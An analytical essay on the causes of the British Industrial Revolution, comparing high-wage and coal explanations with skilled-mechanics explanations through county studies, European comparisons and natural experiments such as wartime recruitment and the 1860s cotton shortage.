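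The Society for the History of Technology's *John R. Harris* summarizes Harris's conclusion that methods of burning coal were much harder to export than machines, because only experienced workers could carry them abroad. A visitor could therefore copy a drawing of a furnace and still fail to make good steel. A French official made a similar point in 1752, writing that "only the eyes and practice can train men in this work".

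The reverberatory furnace shows how craftsmen's knowledge built up. The coal burns in a separate chamber, so it does not contaminate the material that its hot gases heat. Craftsmen were using such furnaces by the sixteenth century, first to make brass and later glass and pottery, and steelmakers adopted them in the 1740s. In 1783 and 1784 Henry Cort patented processes for making wrought iron using a furnace of this kind. Even with that experience to draw on, the Welsh ironmaster Richard Crawshay needed years of trials at his Cyfarthfa works before he could sell the iron in the early 1790s. The puddlers, who worked the iron in the furnace, learned "by doing, not by talking", in the words of a historian whom Meisenzahl and Mokyr quote.

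Coal encouraged finer trades too. The Lancashire watch industry grew up around a seam of low-sulphur coal that suited brass. The mines also trained engineers, including Richard Trevithick and George Stephenson, who developed the steam engine after Watt. But London became a centre of watch and instrument making with no coalfield nearby, because it had rich customers and a busy port and could bring in coal by sea. A place could therefore develop a precision workforce without nearby coal, and London's example is closer to Allen's explanation of where skill came from.

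Foreign employers were willing to pay for British workers, as we would expect if those workers knew things that foreigners did not. John Holker took skilled Lancashire workmen to the cotton industry in Rouen, and in 1755 he advised the French authorities on how to recruit more, telling them to pay the workers' travel costs and look for Catholics. After 1815, British puddlers in France earned so much more than their French colleagues that the local workers resented it.

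Emigrants late in the century had experience with machines and processes that Britain already used, so their high pay is weak evidence of which country had better mechanics before industrialization. Mokyr therefore stresses that British technicians were already going to France after the peace of 1714, though he has examples rather than numbers.

Hiring the right people did not always work either. The French government brought in William Wilkinson, brother of the man who bored Watt's cylinders, to set up the ironworks at Le Creusot. This was the Burgundy works that, on Allen's account, lost money because its coal was too expensive. In steel the problem was different, because the French had the money and the motive but could not get the skill.

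### Shortages in Britain

Good workmen were hard to find in Britain as well. Boulton and Watt delivered engines late, provided no service after a sale and lost millwrights to competitors and foreign recruiters. Bad castings were the most common reason their early engines ran poorly. In 1791 Boulton begged the engineer John Rennie to lend him a man for nine days. Rennie refused because Danish and American agents had taken some of his best workmen, and he was already making foremen of men who were scarcely fit for the lowest jobs. That year he also complained that high pay in the cotton trade had drawn many of London's best clockmakers and instrument makers away from the city.

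Customers waiting for an engine had already decided that it was worth the price, so the limit was workmanship, and more mechanics would have meant more engines sooner. These delays are some of the most direct evidence for the skill-supply account, but the evidence comes mostly from the years after the new machines had proved profitable. It shows that a shortage of skilled mechanics limited how fast the machines spread by about 1790, but not that the same shortage had held them back in 1750, when few people were trying to build them.

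Boulton and Watt recruited from neighbouring trades, and Watt noted in 1794 that many of their engineers had trained as millwrights, architects or surveyors. The firm also reduced its need for skill by offering engines in a standard range of sizes, so that it could keep spare parts in stock, and by dividing production into narrow, clearly defined tasks. Mokyr describes a similar pattern elsewhere, in which engineers designed machines more ingeniously so that people needed less skill to run them. The scarcity of mechanics evidently encouraged invention, as the scarcity of spinners may have done, and the resulting inventions let the available mechanics do more.

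### Which came first, the mechanics or the demand for them?

Watt, Arkwright and Crompton all succeeded, whereas inventors who never found the right craftsman usually left no record. A list of abandoned projects, with the reason for each failure, would let historians count how many inventors lacked a good metal founder and how many lacked a buyer, but no such list exists. These three cases can show that skill was necessary for those machines, but not that it was scarcer than customers.

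Skill may also have been a result of industrialization. Mechanics learn by building machines, so a country with reasons to build more machines would end up with better mechanics. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that growth in textiles produced more skill in turn, and they mention research linking the growth of skilled labour to the spread of steam engines. Kitsikopoulos, in *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, uses engines' fuel consumption to trace engineering skill over the eighteenth century and finds that skill improved unevenly. We would expect this if engineers were partly learning from the engines, but fuel consumption is an indirect measure of skill because it also depends on design.

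Apprenticeship responded to demand. Meisenzahl and Mokyr cite Karine van der Beek's finding that between 1710 and 1772 the system turned out more apprentices in skilled trades such as machine building and precision instruments, especially in the industrializing Midlands, where employers most wanted them. The fees that masters charged in these trades did not rise in the long run relative to fees in other trades. Mokyr sees this flexibility as a British strength and attributes it partly to weak guilds. It also supports Allen's argument, because if the supply of mechanics could expand this easily when employers wanted them, a lack of mechanics is less likely to have held Britain back for long.

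Allen replies more directly about the spinning jenny, which he calls "not rocket science". He argues that any competent carpenter could build one, so a lack of skill cannot explain why so few French carpenters did. Kelly and colleagues answer that practically every later advance was much more complicated, which is convincing for the water frame, the larger mules and Watt's engine.

Mokyr accepts part of Allen's argument that prosperity created the skill. He thinks British incomes were well above subsistence and more evenly spread than elsewhere, so a large middle class bought watches, instruments and good cutlery, which kept their makers in work. Those trades were well established before Arkwright or Watt needed them, so the cotton mills did not create them. But high London wages also came before the machines, so the order of events does not show whether wages or skills mattered more.

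The location of the skilled trades is harder for Allen to explain. If high wages paid for training, mechanics should have been most common where ordinary workers earned the most. London fits this pattern, but the toolmakers and smiths who helped Arkwright worked in Lancashire, where labourers' wages were low. Allen could answer that watches are easy to transport, so prosperous southern buyers could have supported northern workshops. That is plausible, but it would mean that local workers' wages had little to do with the mechanics' training.

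## Comparisons across places: English counties, the Netherlands and Belgium

If machinery depended on skilled mechanics, it should have spread fastest where mechanics were most numerous, whereas if it depended on expensive labour, then on the simplest reading it should have spread fastest where wages were highest. Kelly and colleagues tested both ideas by comparing the 41 counties of England, leaving out Scotland and Wales because the data there are sparse.

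### The county study

Kelly and colleagues measured industrialization by the share of a county's men who worked in textiles in 1831 and in 1851, when the census was more reliable. For wages, they used the earnings of farm labourers in the 1760s, before the cotton mills could have affected pay. Farm labourers were free to change jobs, so unskilled men in other trades probably earned about the same.

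Skill was harder to measure because nobody counted mechanics in the eighteenth century, but the 1851 census lists men by occupation, age and place of birth. A man in his sixties in 1851 would usually have started an apprenticeship in the late 1790s, under a master who had trained a generation earlier. Kelly and colleagues therefore measured a county's skill by the share of men born there, aged 60 to 69 in 1851, who were mechanics or toolmakers. In most counties, the number of these men living there was close to the number born there, so few seem to have moved.

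Each result is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. The ranges below extend two standard errors either side of the 2020 estimates, and roughly cover the values consistent with the data.

| County characteristic | Elasticity of textile employment, 1831 | Elasticity of textile employment, 1851 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics and toolmakers | 2.0 (1.1 to 3.0) | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.4) |
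| Farm wage in the 1760s | −6.1 (−9.8 to −2.4) | −4.5 (−7.4 to −1.6) |
| Access to markets | 0.8 (0.2 to 1.3) | 0.5 (0.1 to 1.0) |
| Distance from coal | 0.2 (−0.9 to 1.4) | 0.0 (−0.9 to 0.9) |
| Literacy | −1.4 (−5.4 to 2.6) | −0.2 (−3.2 to 2.8) |
| Local banks | −0.1 (−1.0 to 0.8) | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.1) |

If two counties were otherwise alike but one had 10 per cent more mechanics, we would expect its share of men working in textiles in 1831 to be about 21 per cent higher. If instead its farm wage were 10 per cent higher, we would expect that share to be about 44 per cent lower. Skill, wages, market access and latitude together account for about 70 per cent of the variation in this share between counties.

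The estimates for coal, literacy and banks are too imprecise to show that these had no effect. For 1831, the estimated effect of doubling a county's distance from coal ranges from nearly halving its textile employment to more than doubling it. In 2020 Kelly and colleagues wrote that literacy, access to capital and closeness to coal had "no power" to predict industrialization. In the version published in 2023, they changed this to "little explanatory power", which is a fairer description, but kept their main conclusion about wages and skill.

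In the mid-eighteenth century Gloucestershire dominated the English woollen industry, but it failed to mechanize, and by 1851 the factories of West Yorkshire had left it far behind. Gloucestershire had few mechanics in the 1790s. The historian Jennifer Tann, whom Kelly and colleagues quote, blamed the region's lack of heavy iron or precision engineering, which left it without skilled men to draw on. The county produced iron but sent it to Birmingham to be worked. Gloucestershire manufacturers seem to have paid about as much for coal as those in Yorkshire, so fuel prices do not explain the decline.

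The two counties made slightly different cloth, however. Yorkshire had taken up worsted, which is made from combed wool, by about 1720. Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek (2021), in *The Wheels of Change*, note that worsted was easier than ordinary wool to spin on machines designed for cotton. Some of Yorkshire's advantage may therefore have come from the fibre.

### What the county figures measure

The skill measure depends on very few people. In the lecture slides *The Industrial Revolution and the Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, Mokyr (2023) counts only 2,680 mechanics and 1,539 toolmakers among more than 700,000 men over 60 in England and Wales. That is about a hundred per English county, and small rural counties must have had far fewer, so a few men could noticeably change the figure for such a county.

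Kelly and colleagues also looked at blacksmiths, millwrights, watchmakers, gunsmiths, locksmiths and sheet-metal workers. The numbers of watchmakers, gunsmiths and locksmiths predicted little, which is surprising given how much watchmakers helped Arkwright. They explain this by arguing that occupations changed quickly, and that many toolmakers and machine builders of 1851 had trained under watch-tool makers or millwrights. That is plausible, but it means that the census records the occupations these men had moved into by 1851, and some may have become mechanics because a mill hired them. A carpenter's apprentice who found work repairing spinning mules in 1810 would be counted as evidence of mechanical skill in the 1790s.

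The measure of industrialization counts only men, although many of the workers in the early mills were women and children. It also includes every man in the trade, whether or not he used a machine. Since cotton weavers worked almost entirely by hand until the 1820s, many of the men in the 1831 figures were probably handloom weavers. The study is therefore better at explaining where the textile industry grew than where manufacturers mechanized.

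With 41 counties, a few unusual ones can also affect the result. Kelly and colleagues in effect remove either Staffordshire or Shropshire by adding a separate term for it, and the notes to their tables are inconsistent about which county belongs to which year. They did test whether neighbouring counties were distorting the results and found no sign of it.

### Watchmakers' fees as an instrument

The main worry is that mills increased the number of mechanics, rather than the other way round. By the late 1790s Lancashire had been building cotton machinery for over twenty years, so a boy born there had more reason than most to learn the trade. VoxEU's *Human Capital Formation During First Industrial Revolution* describes a project that looked for an effect of machinery on skill by sorting more than 2.6 million English male workers by skill and comparing counties with different numbers of steam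 engines.

Kelly and colleagues tried to deal with this by using an instrument, something that predicts how many mechanics a county had but has no other connection to its textile industry. They chose the fees that masters in the London Watchmakers' Company charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780. Fees should have been low where many skilled metalworkers were competing for apprentices. If the counties with low fees also had higher textile employment, the reason should be that they already had more skill, since mills built in the 1790s could not have affected fees in 1750.

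The result held when fees were the only instrument. The elasticity for skill in 1831 was 3.2, compared with 2.1 in the same regression without an instrument, but the estimate was much less precise, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 5.5. The standard statistic for how well fees predict skill is about 7 in the simplest version, below the minimum of 10 that economists usually look for. The estimated wage effect also became weaker, and for 1851 it was no longer clearly different from zero.

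Low fees might also reflect low local wages, so Kelly and colleagues divided the fee by the farm wage and found that the ratio still predicted skill. Low fees could also mean that the training was worth less. *Flexible Supply of Apprenticeship in the British Industrial Revolution* raises a similar possibility, that Britain could train extra workers easily but only to a low standard, though it cites foreign demand for British mechanics as evidence against this. The fee data also come from a guild that about 80 per cent of Lancashire's watchmakers never joined, so they cover only a minority of the trade in the most important cotton county.

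The instrument fails if low fees reflected something else that helped textiles, such as a busy local economy with few restrictions on trade. The fee data also run to 1780, when the jenny and the water frame were already in use, so only the earlier fees clearly predate the cotton boom.

In some versions, Kelly and colleagues add closeness to coal as a second instrument, because coal supported the metal trades in which mechanics trained. In these figures, it predicts skill better than the fees do. A county twice as far from coal had about a quarter fewer mechanics, which, with a skill elasticity of 2.5, would mean half as many men in textiles. When Kelly and colleagues say that coal explains little, they mean once skill is held constant. Coal could still have been a major cause if it was why the mechanics were there.

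Mokyr's slides use another version of the test, in which water power and the supply of mechanics explain over 85 per cent of the variation in all industrial employment in 1831. In the 2020 version, water power made no clear difference to textiles. The slides also use farm wages as an instrument for skill, which assumes that wages affected industry only through skill. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results, where low wages had a large effect of their own. Perhaps wages affected textiles differently from other industries, but the conflict makes the wage figure harder to interpret.

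Cheap labour may not have attracted manufacturers. Kelly and colleagues treat low farm wages mainly as a sign of poor soil, and wages follow other measures of soil quality fairly closely. People on poor land had more reason to take up spinning, weaving or metalwork, and the hills where many of them lived also had fast streams.

### Metals and traditional trades

In metalworking, by contrast, a county twice as far from coal as another employed about a third fewer men in 1851. Staffordshire, Warwickshire and Worcestershire, which had been centres of metalwork since at least the sixteenth century, employed more than three times as many men in metals as their closeness to coal and markets would predict. The number of mechanics and toolmakers made no clear difference to employment in metalworking.

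Kelly and colleagues explain that ironworkers needed the older skills of smelting and forging, which the West Midlands had built up over centuries. This agrees with Harris's findings on furnace work. But the statistical evidence for this explanation depends on a variable that only marks three counties, so it also includes the effects of anything else they had in common, such as having coal and iron ore in the same place. An advocate of the factor-price account could fairly argue that cheap fuel determined where the metal industry developed.

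Kelly and colleagues also tested whether a county's mechanics predicted its employment in shoemaking, woodworking, clothing and food, which had changed little by 1851. They did not predict employment in any of these trades, which makes it less likely that counties with many mechanics simply had more craftsmen of every kind.

### Medieval watermills and millwrights

Millwrights built watermills and the shafts and gears inside them, and several well-known engineers, including John Rennie, trained as millwrights. Mokyr and colleagues traced the number of millwrights back to the Middle Ages, which avoids the problem that the cotton industry may have created the skill.

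They began with the watermills recorded in the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's 1086 survey of England. Almost all of these mills ground grain. From the thirteenth century, cloth makers also used water power for fulling, or pounding woollen cloth to thicken it. Millwrights built both kinds of mill, so a place with many grain mills would have had millwrights who could build fulling mills, and later other machinery, and who trained apprentices.

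To test this, Mokyr and colleagues divided England into districts and used tax records to count apprentices to wrights between 1710 and 1750. They measured the textile industry by the number of apprentices to drapers and clothiers, who organized the cloth trade. Each extra mill per 10,000 people in 1086 was associated with 0.14 more wrights' apprentices per 10,000 people over 600 years later. Districts with more medieval mills also had more textile and iron production, but not more production in industries that didn't use such machinery. They estimate that wrights account for 30 to 70 per cent of the connection between the mills and later industry.

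The link between watermills in 1086 and millwrights in 1710 hardly changed when Mokyr and colleagues allowed for a long list of geographical features. This check matters because a district with streams that suited watermills in 1086 would still have had them in 1710, and might have needed millwrights for that reason alone. Mokyr and colleagues also point to mills that people abandoned after the Black Death. If the landscape alone decided where mills stood, people should have rebuilt most of them once the population recovered, but they rebuilt only a few.

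Worsted cloth did not need fulling, and before 1750 its makers did not settle near the old mill sites. After 1750, when they began to need more complicated machinery, they moved to districts where there had been many mills. Mokyr and colleagues think they moved partly to find skilled wrights. But some of the new machines ran on water power, so the makers may also have moved for the streams.

Mokyr and colleagues say that their study does not directly explain the location of the Industrial Revolution, because its main results end in 1750. This limitation matters for the West Country. Fulling mills had helped draw the cloth industry to the hills of both the north and the west, and the same districts remained its main centres until the eighteenth century, but the west failed to mechanize. Millwrights may have been useful to a textile district, but they were not enough without the metalworkers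 whom Kelly and colleagues emphasize.

### Why the counties cannot explain the country

*The Last Crusade Fighting for the Holy Land of Industrialism*, a post on the Progress Forum website, presents the county study as support for the theory that Britain invented and adopted machinery because of its craftsmen's skill. Kelly and colleagues say their wage result "helps put to rest" theories that high wages induced invention. But the study compares English counties with one another, whereas Allen compares England with other countries.

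Both comparisons can be right, as the invented cloth example from earlier shows. There, the machine is cheaper than handwork at any wage above 6 pence a day. Suppose that workers earn 9 pence in southern England, 7 pence in the north and 5 pence in France:

| Place | Daily wage | Cloth made by hand | Cloth made by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern England | 9 pence | 100 pence | 85 pence |
| Northern England | 7 pence | 80 pence | 75 pence |
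| France | 5 pence | 60 pence | 65 pence |

The machine is worth using in both parts of England but not in France. Once it exists, a manufacturer who can sell throughout England will build his mill in the north, where cloth is cheapest to make. A study of English counties would then find that low wages attracted industry, even though high English wages were the reason to use the machine at all. Allen's figures for living standards fit this pattern, since northern labourers earned less than Londoners but about 50% more than Italians.

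The example also reveals a difficulty for Allen. French cloth made by hand costs 60 pence, less than any English cloth, so English manufacturers would need tariffs or high transport costs to protect them until the machine improved. If French workers were also less productive, their cloth would cost more than 60 pence, but this would weaken the reason for using machines in England and not in France.

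The county study is stronger evidence against the idea that high wages made individual manufacturers mechanize. Southern clothiers paid more for labour than their northern rivals and already had workers, customers and capital, but many did not adopt the machines. The counties shared laws and much the same technical knowledge, so these cannot explain the difference, but local skill might.

Inventors were less concentrated in low-wage areas than textile workers were. Kelly and colleagues cite a list of 35 major inventions from 1751 to 1800, of which 19 came from Birmingham, Manchester or Yorkshire and 8 from London. London had the highest wages in the country and just over a tenth of England's population. It also had many instrument makers, so its inventions are consistent with both the factor-price and the skilled-mechanics explanations.

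Low wages did not last in the industrial counties either. Money wages there rose by 80 to 90 per cent between the 1760s and the 1830s, compared with 15 to 25 per cent in farming counties. Northern counties that had been among the lowest-paid in England were among the highest-paid by the end of that period. Whatever first brought textiles to Lancashire, its manufacturers had a growing reason to save labour by the time they were installing power looms.

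### Comparing mechanics between countries

The skill-supply account also depends on Britain having had better mechanics than other countries, which English data cannot show. Mokyr relies on contemporary opinion, on inventions made abroad but first put to use in Britain, and on the movement of craftsmen and inventors. Friedrich Koenig, a Saxon who invented a steam-powered printing press, lived in London from 1806 to 1817 because he needed British workmen to develop it. English workers also moved abroad. A witness told Parliament in 1825 that 15,000 to 20,000 were living in France, though modern historians think there were somewhat fewer. Most of these examples come from a time when British industry was already ahead.

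Mokyr also argues that even if British workers were on average only slightly better than French ones, Britain could still have had far more people of exceptional ability. In his example, skill follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Raising the average by 1 per cent increases the number of people scoring above 140 by about half.

About 1 person in 30,000 meets that threshold, whereas Mokyr estimates that 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force drove technical progress. If the threshold were set at the top 2.5 per cent instead, the same rise in the average would increase the number of people above it by about a quarter. That would still be a useful advantage, but probably not enough on its own to explain why the French could not make Huntsman's steel.

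Mokyr also cites a comparison of British and French patents by Hallman, Hanlon and Rosenberger. In both countries, progress in some technologies helped inventors in many others, and the pattern of these connections was similar. But the British worked more on the technologies with the most connections, including machinery, iron, coal and shipbuilding. That could have made British invention faster even if individual British inventors were no better. The comparison doesn't explain why they chose those fields, though cheap coal is an obvious candidate.

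### The Netherlands: high wages without an early lead

The Netherlands is the most difficult case for Allen. Despite Amsterdam's high wages, large-scale factory industry came to the country only in the second half of the nineteenth century. Allen argues that the Dutch had no cheap coal. They burned peat, and although Amsterdam could import coal by sea, it cost more there than at an English pithead.

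This answer works for coke smelting and the early steam engine. It works less well for cotton spinning, because jennies needed no fuel and the first English mills ran on water. For cotton, Allen has to rely instead on the fact that the Dutch had no large industry to mechanize. The Netherlands is also flat and has few fast streams, which may have mattered more to a mill owner than the price of coal.

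The Dutch case is also a problem for the skill-supply account. If a prosperous middle class kept skilled craftsmen in work in Britain, as Mokyr argues, it should have done the same in the Netherlands, which had been rich for longer. The Dutch also had well-known instrument makers and thousands of windmills, which sawed timber and pressed oil as well as draining land. If watermills gave England skilled millwrights, windmills should have done the same for the Netherlands.

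Kelly and colleagues could answer that Dutch craftsmen lacked the experience of heavy metalwork that cheap coal had given the English. This is reasonable, but it makes their explanation depend on coal almost as much as Allen's does. Mokyr also thinks that rich economies in the Low Countries and elsewhere eventually declined because poorer neighbours attacked them or their own elites took too much of the gains. He thinks Britain was safer because it was an island with a strong navy and a powerful Parliament. That may be true, but it has little to do with wages or mechanics.

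### Belgium: coal, low wages and borrowed mechanics

Belgium was the first country on the Continent to industrialize. It had coal around Liège and in Hainaut, and its wages were well below Dutch wages. The same king ruled both countries between 1815 and 1830, so differences in government explain less of the contrast between them than they would elsewhere.

On the factor-price account, coal explains where Newcomen engines were used. *What If They Gave an Industrial Revolution and Nobody Came*, another Progress Forum post, quotes the argument that the engines were simply built where there was coal mining. Belgium had the Continent's largest coal-mining industry and, after Britain, the most engines. Foreign mine owners knew about the engine and could buy parts for it and hire English mechanics to install it, so ignorance or a lack of skill can't explain why so few of them installed one.

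Mokyr cites the same mechanics as evidence that skill was important. He names William Cockerill, John Hodson and Thomas Ainsworth as pioneers of industry in the Low Countries. Cockerill, from Lancashire, settled in the wool town of Verviers around 1799 and built spinning machines there. His son John later ran a large engineering works near Liège. The Belgians needed British knowledge to get started, but they could hire it. A shortage of mechanics is therefore a better explanation for why Belgium industrialized after Britain than for a long delay in a country where the machines were profitable.

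The area around Liège already had a large gunmaking trade, so Cockerill was working among people who knew something about metal. Belgium, like the English Midlands, had coal and metalworkers in the same place, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

Belgian wages, however, are a problem for Allen. If expensive labour encouraged mechanization, the Dutch, whose wages were higher, should have adopted spinning machines before the Belgians, but the Belgians adopted them first. In *Industrialization in the Low Countries, 1795–1850* (1976), long before his debate with Allen, Mokyr argued that low wages helped Belgium and high wages held the Dutch back. Manufacturers who paid their workers less made higher profits and could invest more in new equipment. Kelly and colleagues later found a similar pattern across English counties.

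Belgian manufacturers adopted machines that the British had already invented and improved, so the Belgian case does not contradict Allen's claim about why the machines were invented in Britain. By 1800 the best spinning machines saved so much labour that they could be profitable even where wages were low. Allen's account is consistent with Belgian manufacturers buying them then, but it does not explain why the Dutch, who had higher wages, were slower to do so. To explain that, he needs to show that the Dutch had some other disadvantage, such as in coal.

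### Coal and the growth of European cities

Two countries differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of coal. In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (2021), Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke instead compared cities across Europe. They asked whether cities near coalfields grew faster than others once people had machines and furnaces that could use coal.

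Growing cities may have encouraged people to look for coal nearby, so the researchers used the location of Carboniferous rocks as an instrument for closeness to coal. These rocks contain most of Europe's coal and formed about 300 million years ago, so their location cannot depend on where cities later grew. The researchers found that closeness to coal had a strong effect on city size from 1800 onwards, and estimated that it explained at least 60 per cent of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900. The effect remained when they left out the United Kingdom.

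This result need not contradict the English county result, because the two studies measure different things. Kelly and colleagues looked at textile workers in a period when most mills still ran on water power, and they held skill constant. Fernihough and O'Rourke looked at whole cities over a period that included railways, steam-powered factories and cheap iron, and they did not separate the effect of coal as fuel from the effect of the skilled trades that grew up around it. Coal could have mattered little to the running costs of a Lancashire cotton mill in 1790 and a great deal to the growth of a German city in 1870.

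The city study supports Allen's emphasis on energy but does not test his emphasis on wages. It also fits the skill-supply account if coalfields produced mechanics on the Continent as they did in England. It would help to know whether cities near coal but without a metalworking tradition grew as fast as cities like Liège, which had both.

City populations are also an imperfect measure of economic growth, because a coalfield city could grow by drawing people from elsewhere. Some of the extra growth near coal may therefore have displaced growth in towns further away, just as Yorkshire's woollen industry grew partly by taking business from Gloucestershire's.

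## Natural experiments: what happened when labour or materials suddenly became scarce

### Why a sudden change is a better test

Wages and machines affect each other, so it is hard to tell which came first by comparing places. Manufacturers may buy machines because labour is expensive, but machines can also put people out of work and push wages down. Something else, such as a busy port nearby, may bring both higher wages and new ideas. The problem is worst for whole countries because, as Caprettini points out in *Where have all the workers gone?*, only one country industrialized first, and comparing it with its neighbours hardly produces credible statistics.

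Economists therefore look for natural experiments, events that made labour scarce in some places but not others for reasons unrelated to machinery. If machines then spread faster where labour became scarce, the shortage is the likely cause.

A sudden shortage also avoids the objection that English workers were paid more only because they produced more. When an army takes men from a village, the men who stay are no better fed or trained than the year before, so if their pay goes up, the farmer is paying more for the same work.

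### Farm labour during the French wars

Britain was at war with France almost continuously from 1793 to 1815. The navy grew from about 16,000 men in 1792 to about 160,000 in 1812, and by 1813 the armed forces had more than 350,000 men. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2022) puts that total at 10 to 14 per cent of the adult male labour force. Some districts lost far more men than others, and wages rose more where recruitment was heavier. In 1800 a writer on Yorkshire farming reported that pay had gone up by 20 to 25 per cent because the army and navy had taken so many men.

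Voth and his co-authors asked whether farmers who lost more workers also bought more machines. Threshing, or beating the grain out of the harvested crop, took about half of the labour on English farms between November and March. The Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle had invented a threshing machine before the wars. It was expensive and unreliable, and at first only farmers in northern England, where farm wages were higher, used it. A witness from Buckinghamshire later said that a machine could thresh in two months what had taken men ten months.

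The researchers traced about 15,000 soldiers and 30,000 sailors to their birthplaces from military pay records. They found 4,875 machines for 1790 to 1830 in newspaper advertisements for farm sales, which usually included the machinery, and in government surveys of agriculture. About four-fifths were threshers, horse rakes and other machines that replaced manual work. The rest, such as turnip cutters, prepared animal feed, which farmers had hardly done before, so these machines created work. If recruitment spread machines by taking workers away, it should have led farmers to buy threshers but not turnip cutters.

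The results broadly fit this prediction. Areas with one standard deviation more recruits had 0.2 standard deviations more labour-saving machines. Controlling for population, soil, the number of farm advertisements and other local differences shrank the association to less than a third of that size but did not eliminate it. For the feed machines, the association fell to almost nothing, although army recruitment on its own still had a small positive association with them.

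Causation could still run the other way if farm workers who had lost their jobs to threshers joined the army. To rule this out, the researchers used the depth of the sea as an instrument for naval recruitment. Each captain had to find his own crew, often by force. A large warship needed about 15 metres of water to anchor, and its men could row only a limited distance to seize recruits on shore. Among places equally close to the coast, those nearer deep water should therefore have lost more men, and farmers there had no other obvious reason to want more threshers.

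Two districts in Norfolk, Smithdon and Clackclose, illustrate the method. They had similar soil and about 1,000 people each, but Smithdon was 2.4 kilometres from deep water and Clackclose was 39 kilometres away. The navy recruited in Smithdon but not in Clackclose, and the researchers found 14 labour-saving machines in Smithdon and 7 in Clackclose.

Voth and colleagues report that, across the whole coast, doubling recruitment led to one extra machine per area, compared with an average of about 1.4. The effect is large but imprecisely estimated. When they also allow for differences between regions, the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the central estimate. The estimate is also many times larger than the simple association between naval recruitment and machines. They attribute much of the difference to poor records, because they had lists for only about a third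 of the navy's ships and could match only about a third of the listed sailors to a place.

Several checks support the method. Distance from deep water did not predict army recruitment, the location of the main commercial ports or the number of feed machines. Where the navy recruited nobody, distance did not predict the number of threshers and similar machines either. One possible weakness is that the fleet's need for bread may have raised demand for grain, which would also have encouraged nearby farmers to buy threshers but not turnip cutters.

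### Whether the effect depended on mechanics

The same researchers used apprenticeship records from 1710 to 1791 to find where blacksmiths, wheelwrights and watchmakers had trained before the wars. In areas with no such apprentice, or only one, heavier recruitment made no clear difference to the number of labour-saving machines. In areas with two or more, doubling recruitment went with roughly a quarter of a machine more per area. (This comes from the simple association, which gives much smaller effects than the coastal method.)

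Farmers seem to have replaced missing workers with machines only if someone nearby could build and repair them. But the war changed only the supply of labour, and the location of mechanics had older causes. Places that trained several mechanics may also have had richer or better-informed farmers. Farmers also responded more strongly to labour shortages where there were country banks, so the number of mechanics may partly indicate how commercial the local economy was. In the 2026 version of their paper, Voth and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing only that the effect of labour scarcity "appears to be larger" where mechanical skills were abundant.

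The study also has some evidence on invention. From 1841 to 1872 the Royal Agricultural Society tested new threshing machines in competitions, and makers based near places that had adopted more threshers entered more productive designs. This fits Paul David's idea of local learning, in which people improve the machines they use. Again, early adoption went with more entries only in places that had trained at least two mechanics. The sample is small: 306 machines from fewer than 70 makers. All the machines ran on steam, while none of the farm machines in the earlier data did, so the makers were improving a rather different product.

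### The cotton shortage of the 1860s

The best evidence that a shortage can change what people invent concerns a material, raw cotton. In 1860 Britain bought 77 per cent of its raw cotton from the United States and 17 per cent from India. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports. The output of Britain's cotton mills fell by as much as half, and the mills had to rely much more on Indian cotton.

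Indian cotton was harder to use. Its seeds were small and clung to the fibre, and the machines that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut Indian fibres short. It also arrived full of leaves and dirt, some of which middlemen had added to increase the weight. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, used British patents to find out whether inventors worked on these problems.

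He compared the three kinds of machinery that mattered most for Indian cotton with 19 other kinds used in preparing and spinning fibres. The three were gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibre; and the parts of carding machines that remove dirt. Before the war they accounted for about 4 to 6 per cent of patents for all 22 kinds. Their share rose above 15 per cent during the war, peaked in 1863, and fell back to 6 per cent by 1867. Patents for the other 19 kinds did not increase.

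Inventors reacted within a year. Improvements to carding machines came first because mill owners could fit them to equipment they already had. One large machine maker, Dobson & Barlow of Bolton, took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines during the war. Gins often needed a completely new design, so patents for them peaked later, in 1863 and 1864. Dobson & Barlow went through four gin designs in four years. Hanlon calculates that the waste from spinning Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30 per cent between 1862 and 1868.

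Prices changed in a way that would be surprising without these inventions. When one kind of cotton becomes more plentiful relative to another, its relative price should fall. The price of Indian cotton relative to American did fall at first, reaching its lowest point in early 1862. But it then recovered, and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874, even though Indian cotton was still much more plentiful relative to American than before the war. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American, but their relative prices stayed low. Britain bought too little of either for inventors to develop machinery for them. The new machinery is therefore the most likely reason the relative price of Indian cotton recovered.

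This is strong evidence that inventors respond to the supply of inputs, but it supports Allen less directly than it may seem to. British inventors mostly made a plentiful input easier to use, whereas in Allen's account inventors save a scarce one. Which of these happens depends on how easily one input can replace another, measured by the elasticity of substitution. In the theory that Hanlon tests, inventors favour the more plentiful input if the elasticity is above 1, and that input's relative price rises in the long run if the elasticity is above 2. For Indian and American cotton, one published estimate is 1.96, and Hanlon's own estimates are higher but imprecise. For labour and capital, Allen assumes only 0.2 in his growth model. The cotton shortage therefore can't show that expensive labour leads to labour-saving machines.

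The speed of the response is also hard for Allen to explain. English inventors took more than a century, on Crafts's figures, to respond to the incentive to build a jenny, and only a year or two to respond to the crisis of the 1860s. A sudden crisis attracts more attention than a slow rise in wages, but by 1861 Britain also had a large industry of specialized textile-machine makers, which it had lacked as late as 1760. Proponents of the skill-supply account would emphasize the machine makers.

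### Two shortages of farm labour in the United States

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White landowners ran many of the refugee camps, where they forced Black workers to labour and had people beaten for trying to leave. Many Black families then moved away, often to Chicago and other northern cities. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2014) compared flooded counties with similar nearby counties that stayed dry.

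By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it remained lower until 1970. Total population hardly changed, because white people moved in. Landowners had lost workers whose pay they could keep low through coercion, and the new workers cost more. By 1940 the value of farm equipment had risen well above that in the counties that had not flooded. Hornbeck and Naidu found no such change in counties beside other large southern rivers, so being near a river does not explain it.

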